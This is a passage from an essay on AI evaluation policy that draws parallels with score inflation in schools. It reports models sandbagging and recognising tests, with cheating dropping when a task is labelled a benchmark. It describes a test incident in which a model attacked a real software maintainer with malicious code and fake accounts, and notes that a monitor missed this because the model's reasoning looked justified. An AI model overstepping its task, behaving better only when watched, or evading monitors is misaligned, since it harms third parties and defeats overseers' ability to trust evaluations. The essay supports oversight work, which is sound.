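The developer also decides what to redact from the finished report. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe what kind of material it redacted and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterward.

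The state receives only the redacted version. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full one. The act does exempt any unredacted reports the state holds from public records requests, so lawmakers seem to have expected that officials might sometimes obtain one. The attorney general might be able to get one through a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue, and the best evidence for those grounds could be in the redacted passages.

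The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), a bill introduced on July 29, would close several of these gaps. It would require large developers to hire a "third party verifier" every year. The table compares the bill with the Illinois law.

| | Illinois law | New York bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who can do the audit | A qualified firm that the developer chooses | The developer's choice until 2029; then only firms the state has accredited |
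| Auditors' later jobs with developers | No restriction | The state can ban them for a period |
| Does the auditor check the redactions? | Not required | Required |
| Can the state see the full report? | No explicit right | Yes, on request |
| Who publishes the summary? | Developer | Auditor |
| Does the public get the report itself? | Yes, with redactions | No, only the summary |

The bill would also require the verifier to report where a developer's framework is too vague to check, and whether the developer's public statements contradict the findings. The verifier would have to satisfy the state as well as the developer, since the state could revoke its accreditation. But developers would still choose and pay their own verifiers, so accredited firms could compete to be the least demanding. If the state's new AI office collected the fees and assigned verifiers, as Italy's testing agency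 assigned examiners, most of this pressure to be lenient would disappear.

Either system needs enough competent auditors. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) argues that the Illinois law describes a profession that doesn't exist yet. It also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the law. New York's bill would give the state until July 2028 to write its accreditation rules, but if few firms qualified, developers might have few auditors to choose from, and those auditors might have little time for each developer.

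### The case for letting developers test their own models

Developers can make a reasonable case for doing the testing themselves. Their staff know the model best and may find in a day instructions or tools that an outsider would take weeks to discover. They can test every few days during training, when problems are easier to fix. They can also avoid sharing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A thief with a copy of the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

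The strongest argument for letting developers test their own models is their expertise, because an inexperienced outside evaluator could miss a real danger. But outside evaluators can use the developer's knowledge without giving the developer control of the result. The developer's engineers could help set up the model and suggest better instructions for it, while the evaluator chooses the tasks, runs the final attempts and marks them.

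Secrecy is a weaker objection, because an evaluator can usually send tasks to a model on the developer's computers, or work in the developer's offices, without taking a copy of the weights. Some tests need deeper access, such as the ability to change the model's training or examine its internal workings. The developer can allow these tests on its own machines, though it may then see the evaluator's questions.

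Outsiders can save time by repeating only some of the tests. Chicago retested only about 100 classrooms a year, and Italy sent examiners to fewer than 7% of classes. A regulator could let the developer run 50 tests, then choose five at random for an outsider to repeat. If the developer learned which five only after submitting all its results, it would have a reason to run every test honestly. The outsider could prepare on an earlier version of the model, so that the final check took days rather than months.

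Developers should keep testing their own models in any case, just as teachers should keep marking classwork. The question is whether a developer's own results should be enough for a legal decision.

### Fraud and discretion

Fraud in an AI evaluation would mean inventing a result, deleting a bad one or secretly testing a different model from the one named in the report. There is little public evidence that developers do this, but outsiders have had few ways to find out. Jacob and Levitt had individual answers from more than 700,000 pupil-years of testing, and Dee and colleagues had more than a million exam scores. No comparable collection exists for AI, and there are so few advanced models that an odd pattern in the published scores could easily be chance.

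Discretion is probably the more common problem. Someone has to decide how long a model may work on a task, whether a crashed attempt counts and whether a vague answer is dangerous. Honest people can disagree about these decisions, and the Regents teachers show that such decisions can favor one outcome even without a financial reward. Researchers who have worked on a model for a year may want it to do well even if their pay doesn't depend on the result.

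Suppose a model must refuse at least 95% of 200 dangerous requests to pass, and it refuses 188, or 94%. The developer's staff reread the 12 failures and decide that four of the answers were harmless. The score rises to 192, or 96%, and the model passes. Each of the four corrections may be right. But if the staff had also reread the 188 refusals, they might have found five answers that began with a refusal and then gave useful instructions. The correct score would then be 187, or 93.5%. Staff can make this mistake without being dishonest, and it is the same mistake as re-marking only the exams that narrowly failed.

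As with school tests, the evaluator should write the marking rules before seeing the results, and any recheck should cover both passes and failures. When marking requires judgement, people from outside the company could mark a random sample without knowing the pass mark or which answers the developer had changed.

### Records that would expose both

Outside checks depend on accurate records. A developer's automatic log of its test runs would reveal missing results, and it could also reveal altered ones if each entry included the model's instructions and tools, the limits on time and cost, and the complete output. The logging system could send a digital fingerprint of each entry to the regulator as soon as the run ended. Changing the entry later would produce a different fingerprint, and deleting it would leave the regulator with a fingerprint that matched no entry. An inspector could also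 repeat a few runs to check that the developer had tested the model it named.

The developer should log the first mark for every answer and each later change, including who made it and why, so that auditors can see where staff used discretion. An auditor could then see, for example, if staff had changed 30 marks in the model's favour and none against it. The log should also include changes to the test setup, such as extra time or a new tool, because these can affect a score as much as marking can.

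Most of these records would contain secrets or dangerous material, so the public could not see them in full. But an auditor and the regulator should have full access, and developers could safely publish the number of attempts, exclusions and changed marks. If New York had published how many Regents exam papers moved from fail to pass on a second marking, the public would not have needed a newspaper investigation to discover the problem.

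## Testing when a low score is wanted or the model recognises the test

Schools usually gain from high scores, and AI developers gain from high scores on safety tests. But a high score on a dangerous-capability test can lead to extra safeguards, delays or a blocked release, so the developer has a reason to want a low one. The table shows how this reverses the distortions found in schools.

| Step | School that wants a high score | Developer that wants a low score |
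|---|---|---|
| Preparing for the test | Coaches pupils | Gives the model poor instructions, few tools or little time |
| Choosing what counts | Leaves out weak pupils | Leaves out the strongest version or the most successful runs |
| Choosing the questions | Prefers familiar ones | Prefers ones the model will fail for reasons unrelated to the danger |
| Marking | Turns near misses into passes | Counts doubtful successes as failures |
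| Setting the line | Lowers the pass mark | Raises the threshold for safeguards |

Preparation is probably the biggest worry. A teacher has to do extra work to inflate scores through coaching, but a developer can get a score below the model's real ability just by stopping elicitation early, without altering any records. There is little public evidence that developers have done this deliberately, but a team with a release date has little reason to spend another month making its own model look dangerous.

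Developers have a commercial reason to show off their models' abilities. The ability to find weaknesses in software is useful to defenders as well as attackers, so a developer that advertised record programming scores but reported low hacking scores would face questions about the gap. This incentive does less to discourage low scores on abilities that few customers want, such as running a covert influence campaign.

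### Schools that gained from low marks

Schools want a low score too when officials judge them on progress, because they then look better if their pupils start from a low baseline. In its simplest form:

progress score = score at the end − score at the start

Suppose a class of 30 would average 50 points at age 7 under honest marking, and 80 points at age 11. Its progress score would then be 30. If the teachers mark 10 doubtful cases 6 points lower at age 7, the starting average falls to 48 and the progress score rises to 32, although no child has learned more.

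Most primary schools in England keep children until 11, and the government has judged them on pupils' progress from age 7. Infant schools keep children only until 7, when they move to separate junior schools. A primary school therefore gains from low marks in the assessment at 7, because they are the starting point for measuring progress, while an infant school gains from high marks, because they are its final results.

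Outside markers scored the tests for seven-year-olds until 2003, when teachers took over the assessment. FFT Education Datalab's *We worry about teachers inflating results* (2015) shows that infant schools had slightly higher scores than primary schools before the change, and that the gap then widened sharply. It attributes the widening mainly to lower marks in primary schools rather than generous marking in infant schools. When an infant school became part of a primary school, its apparent advantage faded. Children in the two systems made about the same progress between 5 and 11, so the infant schools are unlikely to have simply taught better.

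Tes' *Infant school KS1 assessments more generous than primaries'* reports on a later analysis that compared pupils with the same test score. In its sample of 2,400 schools in 2018, infant schools were more likely than primary schools to rate pupils as having reached the expected standard when their test scores fell below it.

Teachers in the primary schools may not have been dishonest. FFT Education Datalab calls the assessment of young children highly subjective, and suggests that teachers who also work with older pupils may have a stricter idea of what a high level means. The school mergers don't show how much of the difference came from this and how much from the incentive, because a merger changes both. Either way, junior schools looked worse than they were, because their pupils arrived with higher marks than similar children in primary schools.

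FFT Education Datalab's *Why do pupils who went to infant and first schools* (2018) proposed measuring progress from about age 5, or calculating separate measures for junior schools. But according to its later *How could Key Stage 2 progress measures be calculated in 2024* (2023), scores at 5 are a much poorer guide to results at 11, so an earlier baseline would be fairer but less precise.

American schools had a related reason to hold back when states based targets on pupils' earlier scores, because a good result one year made the next year's target harder. Economists call this a ratchet effect. In *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, Macartney (2016) looked for it in North Carolina data by comparing schools that cover different grades. A school that ends at grade 5, for example, never has to meet a grade 6 target, so it has less to lose from a high grade 5 score than a school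 that runs to grade 8. Macartney found that schools with fewer grades left to teach distorted their teaching less, as the ratchet theory predicts. The distortion came mainly from teachers' effort, and less from moving teachers between classes.

AI laws mostly use fixed thresholds, but a rule based on change would create similar problems. If a regulator required each new model to give 20% fewer dangerous answers than the last, a developer that already knew how to halve them could spread the improvement over three releases. The SAFE AI Act's proposed limit on the growth of capabilities would reward developers for inflating the current model's score. Under a limit of 10 points a year, a developer that recorded this year's model at 50 instead of 40 could release one that scored 60 next year rather than 50.

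### How much elicitation changes a result

Evaluators usually limit how much computing power a model can use on each task. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in 2026 that raising those limits changed models' measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and how fast AI seemed to be improving. In a separate study of cyberattack tasks, the institute concluded that evaluators need to set high limits to understand what recent models can do.

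Suppose a model solves 10% of a set of hacking tasks on a budget of $10 per task, 22% on $100 and 31% on $1,000. An evaluator who stops at $10 will report about a third of what a criminal who can spend $1,000 per task could achieve. Even 31% is a minimum, because the success rate is still rising.

The wording of the instructions also matters. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell a record of a test from a record of ordinary use. Earlier researchers had chosen five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and used them for every other model. Li and colleagues instead used a fifth of the records to find the best combination for each model from a list of 20 questions, then checked their choice on the rest. The fixed set had understated models' ability by up to 0.08 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1, or about a sixth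 of the distance between the two. GPT-5.4 scored almost the same with either set, and nobody could have known in advance which models would improve.

Refusals can also hide an ability, so Anthropic ran an influence-campaign test of Claude Opus 5.5 on a variant with reduced safety training. According to the model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), the variant was more capable than the earlier Claude Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Claude Mythos 5.1.

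### From a low score to a real inability

A low score is evidence that a model can't cause a particular harm only if any model able to cause that harm could also pass the test. If the tasks are harder than a real attack, failing them shows little. Evaluators can instead test a step that every attack of that kind requires, because a model that can't do that step can't carry out the attack alone.

They also need enough attempts. If a model fails 100 times out of 100, its true success rate is probably below 3%, since a model with a 3% rate would fail every time in only about 5% of such tests:

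0.97^100 ≈ 0.05

A 1% success rate would still give an attacker about ten successes in 1,000 attempts. The evaluator must therefore show that the test involved at least as much effort as a real attacker would make, with a margin for better tools that people may invent after release. In 2024, UK AISI published a template for this kind of argument about cyberattacks.

Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 5.5 can't substantially help people create new kinds of chemical or biological weapons is a recent example. Anthropic reports that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across its tests and still had several weaknesses that the company had considered enough to rule out this capability in Mythos 5.1. These weaknesses are more informative than a low average because they show where the model would still need a human expert. However, the comparison supports Anthropic's conclusion only if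 the earlier judgement about Mythos 5.1 was correct.

All of this assumes that the model is trying to score well. A model might instead sandbag, or deliberately score below its true ability, if it had learned to associate high scores with retraining or restrictions. Good tools and a large budget would not necessarily reveal an ability that the model was withholding. A UK AISI study published in December 2025 compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

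### Models that recognise tests

Pupils know when they are taking an exam, and this does little harm because the exam is meant to show their best work. The same is true of a capability test, provided the model performs as well as it can. A safety test, however, is meant to show how the model normally behaves, and a model that recognises the test may behave better than usual. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested.

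Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 at telling the two kinds apart. A score of 0.89 means that, given one record of each kind, the model would rate the one from a test as more test-like about 89% of the time. The newest model from each of the three large American companies did better than its predecessors.

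These models had been asked to look for tests. To find out how often its models do this unprompted, Anthropic has examined signals inside them as they work. An investigator with tools for reading these signals reviews each record, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model seems to have treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. The LessWrong user cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of records, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In cheema's view, Anthropic has hardly estimated whether awareness makes the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

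Models' awareness of being tested can be most common in the most important tests. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, this awareness rises sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with a high degree of autonomy. It is much rarer elsewhere. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) found signs of it in fewer than 5% of cases in every condition for 11 of 15 models, but counted only awareness expressed in the models' written reasoning, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it there.

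### Does recognition change behaviour?

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports an experiment on a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding a sentence to the instructions saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, but a 27-point drop is large enough to take seriously.

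Other evidence is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that several open models behaved much the same whether or not they wrote that they were being tested. It also cites Aranguri and Bloom, who found that awareness made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests in a safety test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that when the company tried to suppress the internal signals of awareness in Mythos Preview, the model cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it. Its tendency to deceive or seek power changed little. Awareness may therefore distort a test of refusals more than a test of deception, at least in that model.

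*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment because the model seemed to have recognised the evaluation.

### The UK institute's study of its own incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was testing models' hacking skills on simulated networks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the conditions were deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters off, to find out what the models could do. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real, unrelated software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. The attempt failed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in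 9 of 43 runs.

Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether it would have stopped if it had known the targets were real. They edited the model's notes on its work so far to add statements that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, then let it continue in a simulation. Even with 16 such statements, it continued the attack in every run. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. But when they only asked the model about the situation, about four statements were usually enough for it to answer that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, so a safety test made only of questions would have missed the problem.

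The institute then built 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them. In each scenario, the model had a hacking task with a permitted target and notes on failed attempts to reach it. The table shows how often each model then attacked an outsider by trying to deliver malicious code, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
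|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or not allowed |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or not allowed |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or not allowed |

GPT-5.5's result shows that a perfect safety score can come from a lack of ability. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that models stopped mainly by practical obstacles might attack more often where attacking is easier.

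### Two explanations for the improvement

The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 did far better, so the company's safety training may have improved. But they also suspected much more often that the scenario was a test of their behaviour, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the improvement came from better training and how much from recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the explanation.

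The newer models' written reasons fit both explanations. A well-trained model would decline because the attack was harmful and give that as its reason, but a model that suspected its behaviour was being tested might give the same reason.

Looking only at runs in which the model shows no sign of recognising the test would help a little. Suppose a new model attacks in 1 of 100 runs and mentions in 80 of the runs that it may be in a test. Even if the attack came in one of the other 20, the attack rate in those runs would be 5%, far below Mythos 5's 60%. That would favour the training explanation. But if the model had recognised all 100 runs as tests without saying so, the comparison would provide almost no information about its ordinary behaviour.

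A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its results look worse than they should. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tools' responses were fabricated, so it may have attacked partly because it believed nobody could get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a safety problem. The July incident supports this recommendation, since Mythos 5 called its targets simulated when they were real people. A regulator should therefore hesitate to excuse a bad result because the model thought the test was fake, or to trust a good one if the model knew it was being watched.

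### Richer lunches on test day

Schools have done something faintly similar. In *Food for Thought*, David Figlio and Joshua Winicki (2005) studied daily lunch menus in a sample of Virginia school districts. Districts with schools at risk of penalties served lunches with substantially more calories on test days, probably to make pupils more alert for a few hours. Other districts did not change their menus. A score raised this way overstates how the pupils would do on an ordinary day.

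The parallel is limited because adults planned the lunches, and a lunch cannot give a child knowledge the child lacks. A model may go from cheating often to almost never cheating during a test, without anyone having planned the change. Figlio and Winicki's method is more useful for AI evaluation than their result. They found the distortion by comparing lunches on test days with lunches on other days, and an evaluator can similarly compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use.

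### Possible remedies

A regulator could set a standard for elicitation that requires developers, for example, to test a version with reduced safety training, try several sets of instructions, and report results at three or more budgets. If the score were still climbing at the largest budget, the developer could not use it to argue that the model lacked the ability. A detailed standard would be easier to enforce than the general wording of the EU's code, but it would soon go out of date, and some developers would do only the minimum.

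The regulator could also pay outside teams to try to show that a developer's reported score is too low. Suppose a developer reports a success rate of 12% on a set of hacking tasks, and a team earns a bonus for every percentage point it can add. If the team reaches 30% with better tools, the regulator learns that the first test was weak. If three good teams add only 2 points, the low score becomes much more believable. UK AISI tried a version of this in November 2024, when it offered bounties for new tests and tools to help assess dangerous capabilities. Because the bonus would give teams a reason to exaggerate, the regulator should repeat their best result on new tasks before acting on it. The teams would also need secure access to the model, since it would be dangerous for better ways of extracting harmful abilities to leak.

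The obvious way to counter evaluation awareness is to make tasks more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built simulated coding work that the tested models could not reliably distinguish from real deployment. Such realism is hard to maintain as models improve. In another experiment, UK AISI put an AI agent in a closed test environment and tried to hide where it was, but the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of a member of staff. Realism can also be dangerous. The July test had a real internet connection, which is how a real software developer became a target, and the institute no longer provides one as standard.

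Evaluators can measure the effect of recognition by running the same task with and without a sentence that calls it a test, as peralice did. A large difference is a clear warning, but a small one may only mean that the model recognised the test both times. Evaluators with access to the model's internal signals could also suppress its awareness of being tested and see what changes, but they would need the developer's cooperation, and the suppression might have other effects on the model.

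The best comparison for a model's test results is its behaviour in ordinary use, although that evidence comes only after release. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that control of AI should depend less on tests before release and more on releasing models in stages and monitoring them. A developer could start with 1,000 business customers and, with their permission, check a random sample of sessions. If the model broke its instructions in 1 of 1,000 test tasks but in 12 of 1,000 similar real ones, the regulator could halt the wider release and discard the test result.

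Human reviewers would need to compare what the model did in those sessions with what the customer had allowed, whatever explanation the model gave. Automatic monitoring would not be enough. After an earlier incident of its own, Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. Even with human review, 1,000 sessions would probably not reveal a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000. A staged release is also a poor way to find out whether a model will help build a weapon.

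## Checking scores with an audit test

Outside examiners and good records can show that a score was obtained honestly, but the score can still mislead. A class that has spent months on 40 likely questions may answer them all without cheating and know little else. Researchers check for this with an audit test, a second test of the same domain that nobody has had reason or chance to prepare for. Scores should rise on both tests if pupils have learned more, so if they rise only on the test that counts, most of the gain probably came from preparing for that test.

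### Estimating how much of a gain is inflated

The two gains, expressed as effect sizes, give an estimate of the inflated share:

inflated share = 1 − (gain on the audit test ÷ gain on the test that counts)

Klein and colleagues made this kind of comparison for Texas, with NAEP as the audit test. From 1994 to 1998, white fourth graders' reading scores rose by 0.13 standard deviations on NAEP. On the state test, gains ranged from 0.31 to 0.49 depending on the group. White pupils gained least, so their gain was 0.31:

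1 − (0.13 ÷ 0.31) = 0.58

About 58% of their gain on the state test did not appear on NAEP. Calling all of that inflation requires four assumptions:

- The two tests cover the same domain. If pupils learned something that only the state test measured, the formula counts that learning as inflation.
- Nobody prepared for the audit test. If schools coached pupils for it too, the formula understates the inflation.
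- Pupils tried equally hard on the audit test in both years.
- The pupils who took the tests were comparable from year to year. Klein and colleagues warned that even the NAEP gains in Texas might be slightly too large, because the state was leaving out more pupils with disabilities.

The formula also becomes unreliable when the gain on the main test is small. If scores rise by 0.05 on the main test and 0.03 on the audit, the inflated share is 40%. An error of 0.02 in the audit gain could change that to 0% or 80%.

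### Every state above average

In the 1980s John Jacob Cannell, a doctor in West Virginia, noticed that the state's pupils kept scoring above the national average although they did badly on other measures. He surveyed the other states and reported in 1987 that the average elementary score in every state was above the national average. People called this the Lake Wobegon effect, after an American radio show's fictional town, where "all the children are above average".

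This was possible because the "national average" was out of date. A test publisher calculated it from a sample of pupils who took the test when it was new, and schools kept comparing their pupils with that sample for years. If scores rose everywhere, every state could be above the old average, whether or not pupils had learned more. Phelps (2010) explains in *The Source of Lake Wobegon* that districts bought these tests and ran them themselves, so they could reuse the same version each year, show teachers the questions in advance and do their own marking.

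Cannell's finding strongly suggested inflation, but it could not show how much of the rise was real. Robert Linn and others compared the rise with NAEP results and concluded that the gains were partly spurious. Linn then worked with Koretz and others to find more direct evidence.

### Giving pupils an old test again

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, audited a large, poor urban district that they agreed not to name. The district had replaced one commercial multiple-choice test with a similar one in 1986, and it published each school's median score. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 third graders in 36 schools.

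The table shows the median school's mathematics score in grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is average for a pupil in the seventh month of third grade.

| Year | Test | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Old test, in its last year of use | 4.25 |
| 1987 | New test, in its first year | 3.7 |
| 1990 | New test, in its fourth year | About 4.3 |
| 1990 | Old test, which the researchers gave again | 3.83 |

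On the old test, pupils in 1990 were about four school months behind those of 1986 in mathematics, although the district's own figures showed a dip in 1987 and then a recovery. The gap between the two tests in 1990 was even larger than it appears in the table, because the publishers had set their national averages seven years apart. On comparable averages, the median school scored six months lower on the old test than on the new one.

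About 750 pupils took both tests in 1990. In mathematics, their median score was at the 67th percentile nationally on the new test and the 51st on the old one. Some schools had much larger gaps. Five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on the old test, and one scored more than three years lower.

The reading results were less clear. Scores on the old test had also fallen by about four months since 1986, but scores on the new test had hardly risen after 1987. By 1990 the median school did about equally well on both tests.

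Koretz and colleagues also wrote a test that matched the content of the district's new test but used other formats, such as open-ended questions. These formats are harder, so the researchers used results from two other districts to put the scores on the same scale. Pupils still scored lower than on the district's test, by 15 percentile points in mathematics and 7 in reading. This suggests that many pupils had learned to answer a particular kind of question. A change in the pupil population is an unlikely explanation, since the share of minority pupils in the typical school had stayed almost the same.

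### Larger gaps in Kentucky and Texas

In the early 1990s, Kentucky introduced a new state test with rewards and penalties for schools. Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron (1998) compared its results with those from NAEP in *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*. The table applies the inflation formula to their figures and to the Texas example.

| Pupils and subject | Gain on state test | Gain on NAEP | Inflated share |
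|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, grade 4 reading, 1992–94 | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| Kentucky, grade 4 mathematics, 1992–96 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 72% |
| Kentucky, grade 8 mathematics, 1992–96 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 75% |
| Texas, grade 4 reading, white pupils, 1994–98 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 58% |

The share for Kentucky reading is above 100% because the NAEP score fell slightly while the state score rose by 0.76 standard deviations in two years. A gain that large should have raised suspicion, since it is about three times the effect of small classes in Tennessee.

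In Texas, score inflation also distorted comparisons between groups. Klein and colleagues found that the gap between Black and white pupils was shrinking fast on the state test, and by 1998 it was about half as large there as on NAEP. On NAEP the gap had widened slightly, so officials who relied on the state test would have wrongly believed that it was closing.

Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* argued that we should expect larger gains on the Texas test than on NAEP because only the Texas test followed the state's curriculum. This is a fair challenge to the assumption that both tests cover the same domain, and it could explain part of the gap. Klein and colleagues doubted that it explained the whole gap, asking how different reading and mathematics in Texas could be from the same subjects elsewhere. The objection is weaker for Kentucky, which designed its test partly to reflect NAEP's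 content.

Klein and colleagues also gave three tests in mathematics and science to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the state test. Schools that did well on one of these tests mostly did well on the others, with correlations between school averages of 0.71 to 0.88. But a school's average on the state mathematics test had almost no relationship with its average on the other mathematics test (a correlation of 0.02).

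This result deserves less weight than the comparison with NAEP. Klein and colleagues did not choose the 20 schools to represent Texas, and they were reluctant to draw conclusions from so few. Education Next pointed out that state scores had the usual strong relationship with poverty across all Texas schools, but not in these 20.

### What pupils improved at in Chicago

Chicago's reforms of the mid-1990s put pressure on pupils as well as schools, because pupils who failed the Iowa Test of Basic Skills could be made to repeat a grade. In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, Jacob (2002) compared Chicago with other Midwestern cities and estimated that the reforms raised Iowa scores by about 0.35 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.25 in reading.

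Pupils also took an Illinois state test, which did not affect promotion or probation in Chicago. Their scores on it kept rising after the reforms, but no faster than before. Taken at face value, this means that close to 100% of the extra gain on the Iowa test was inflation. However, the state test put more weight on problem-solving, and it had stakes of its own because Illinois published the results and had begun using them to put weak schools on a watch list. Teachers may have stopped preparing pupils for the state test once the Iowa test mattered more, which would have hidden some real learning.

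Jacob also compared years in which pupils took an identical version of the Iowa test to see which questions they had improved on. In mathematics, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic skills such as computation, but by only 1.7 points on more complex skills such as estimation and word problems. Pupils could do more arithmetic, but it would be misleading to treat the gain as one in mathematics as a whole.

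In reading, pupils improved about equally on every type of question, but more towards the end of the test. After adjusting for the difficulty of the questions, Jacob found that correct answers rose by 6.7 points in the last fifth of the test and 3.6 points in the first fifth. Pupils seem to have concentrated for longer. Extra effort can raise a score without new knowledge or coaching, and pupils may not make that effort on an audit test that has no consequences for them.

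### Lax security as a rival explanation

Phelps accepts that score inflation is common but blames lax test security. By his count, all but one of the tests Cannell studied carried no formal stakes. In *Dan Koretz's Big Con*, a review of one of Koretz's books, Phelps argues that every high-stakes test Koretz found to be inflated also had poor security. He recommends having outsiders give the tests and changing the questions often.

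Part of the disagreement is over what "high-stakes" means. Phelps counts a test as high-stakes only if it has important, direct consequences, such as a pupil losing a diploma. Koretz and colleagues also counted bad publicity, and in their 1991 paper they wrote only that people in the district perceived its testing as high-stakes. If publicity alone can inflate scores, AI developers have for years had a reason to inflate theirs, because they advertise benchmark results with almost every new model.

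Phelps tested the explanations using Cannell's data. He measured inflation by how far a state's scores were above the national average, after adjusting for its NAEP results. States with lax security averaged 10.6 points above, and those with tight security averaged 8.9. But when he analyzed several factors together in the 20 states with enough data, security had no detectable effect (p = 0.61). States with a high-stakes test had somewhat less inflation than others.

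Phelps concedes that this was a poor check on the security explanation, because states could describe their security for a different test from the one with inflated scores. It is also a poor check on whether stakes cause inflation, because it shows whether a state had any high-stakes test, while the inflated scores came from other tests, most of which had no formal stakes.

The evidence from Chicago suggests that lax security was not the main cause of the gains there. Jacob reports that the rise in cheating he and Levitt had found could explain only an extremely small part of them. In New York, the questions were so predictable that teachers had plenty of material to coach students on, even if nobody saw a test in advance.

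Phelps also argues that coaching barely works. He cites a review of 21 comparisons in which coaching for the SAT, a college entrance exam, raised scores by 0.09 standard deviations in the verbal section and 0.16 in mathematics, which he calls "virtually nothing". But the National Research Council put the average effect of school accountability on learning at 0.08 standard deviations, so coaching effects like these could make a real gain of that size look up to three times as large. A schoolteacher can also coach for a whole year, much longer than a typical SAT course.

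### What the parallel form can settle

Phelps's other main objection is that pupils try harder on a test that counts. If so, the third graders in the 1991 study may have done badly on the old test just because it didn't count.

Koretz and colleagues had planned for this by giving some pupils a parallel form, a different version of the same test with new questions, a few weeks after the district's own testing. Scores on the parallel form had no consequences. The table shows the median national percentiles for the 133 to 136 pupils in each subject.

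| Subject | District's test | Parallel form |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 57 | 55 |
| Mathematics | 78 | 78 |
| Vocabulary | 61 | 63 |

Scores should have fallen if pupils had stopped trying, or if teachers had leaked the exact questions or altered the answer sheets, so the result counts against both the effort explanation and Phelps's security explanation. The result isn't conclusive, because pupils took the parallel form second and the extra practice may have offset a drop in effort. The group was also small and somewhat stronger than the rest of the sample.

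Phelps asks how the district's test could have had real stakes if removing those stakes made no difference. The district published schools' results, which probably put pressure on the schools but very little on the eight-year-olds taking the test. In Chicago, where pupils themselves could be held back, Jacob did find signs of extra effort.

The parallel form can't show whether the district's scores reflected broad learning, because it had the same style and content as the district's test, and a pupil coached for one would do well on both. It also can't rule out Phelps's suggestion that the curriculum had changed since 1986. The researchers' own test is better evidence on that point, since it matched the district's new test and curriculum and pupils still did much worse. But that comparison depends on whether results from the two other districts accurately show how much harder the new formats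 were.

The evidence does not support Phelps's claim that lax security explains all score inflation, though he is right that better security would remove some of it. He also reasonably complains that nobody can repeat the 1991 study without knowing the district or the tests.

### Audit questions inside the main test

A suitable audit test often doesn't exist, and when one does, pupils may not take it seriously. In *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, Koretz and Béguin (2010) therefore proposed putting audit questions inside the main test. Pupils could not tell these questions apart from the rest, so they would have no reason to try less hard on them.

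An audit question tests the same skill as an ordinary one but avoids the features that teachers have learned to expect. For example, an audit question placed among New York's predictable questions on percentages could give a discounted price and ask for the original.

Audit questions may be harder than ordinary ones, so a low score on them means little without a comparison. In this invented example, two schools have similar pupils but face different amounts of pressure.

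| School | Ordinary questions | Audit questions |
|---|---|---|
| Little pressure | 70% | 60% |
| Heavy pressure | 85% | 62% |

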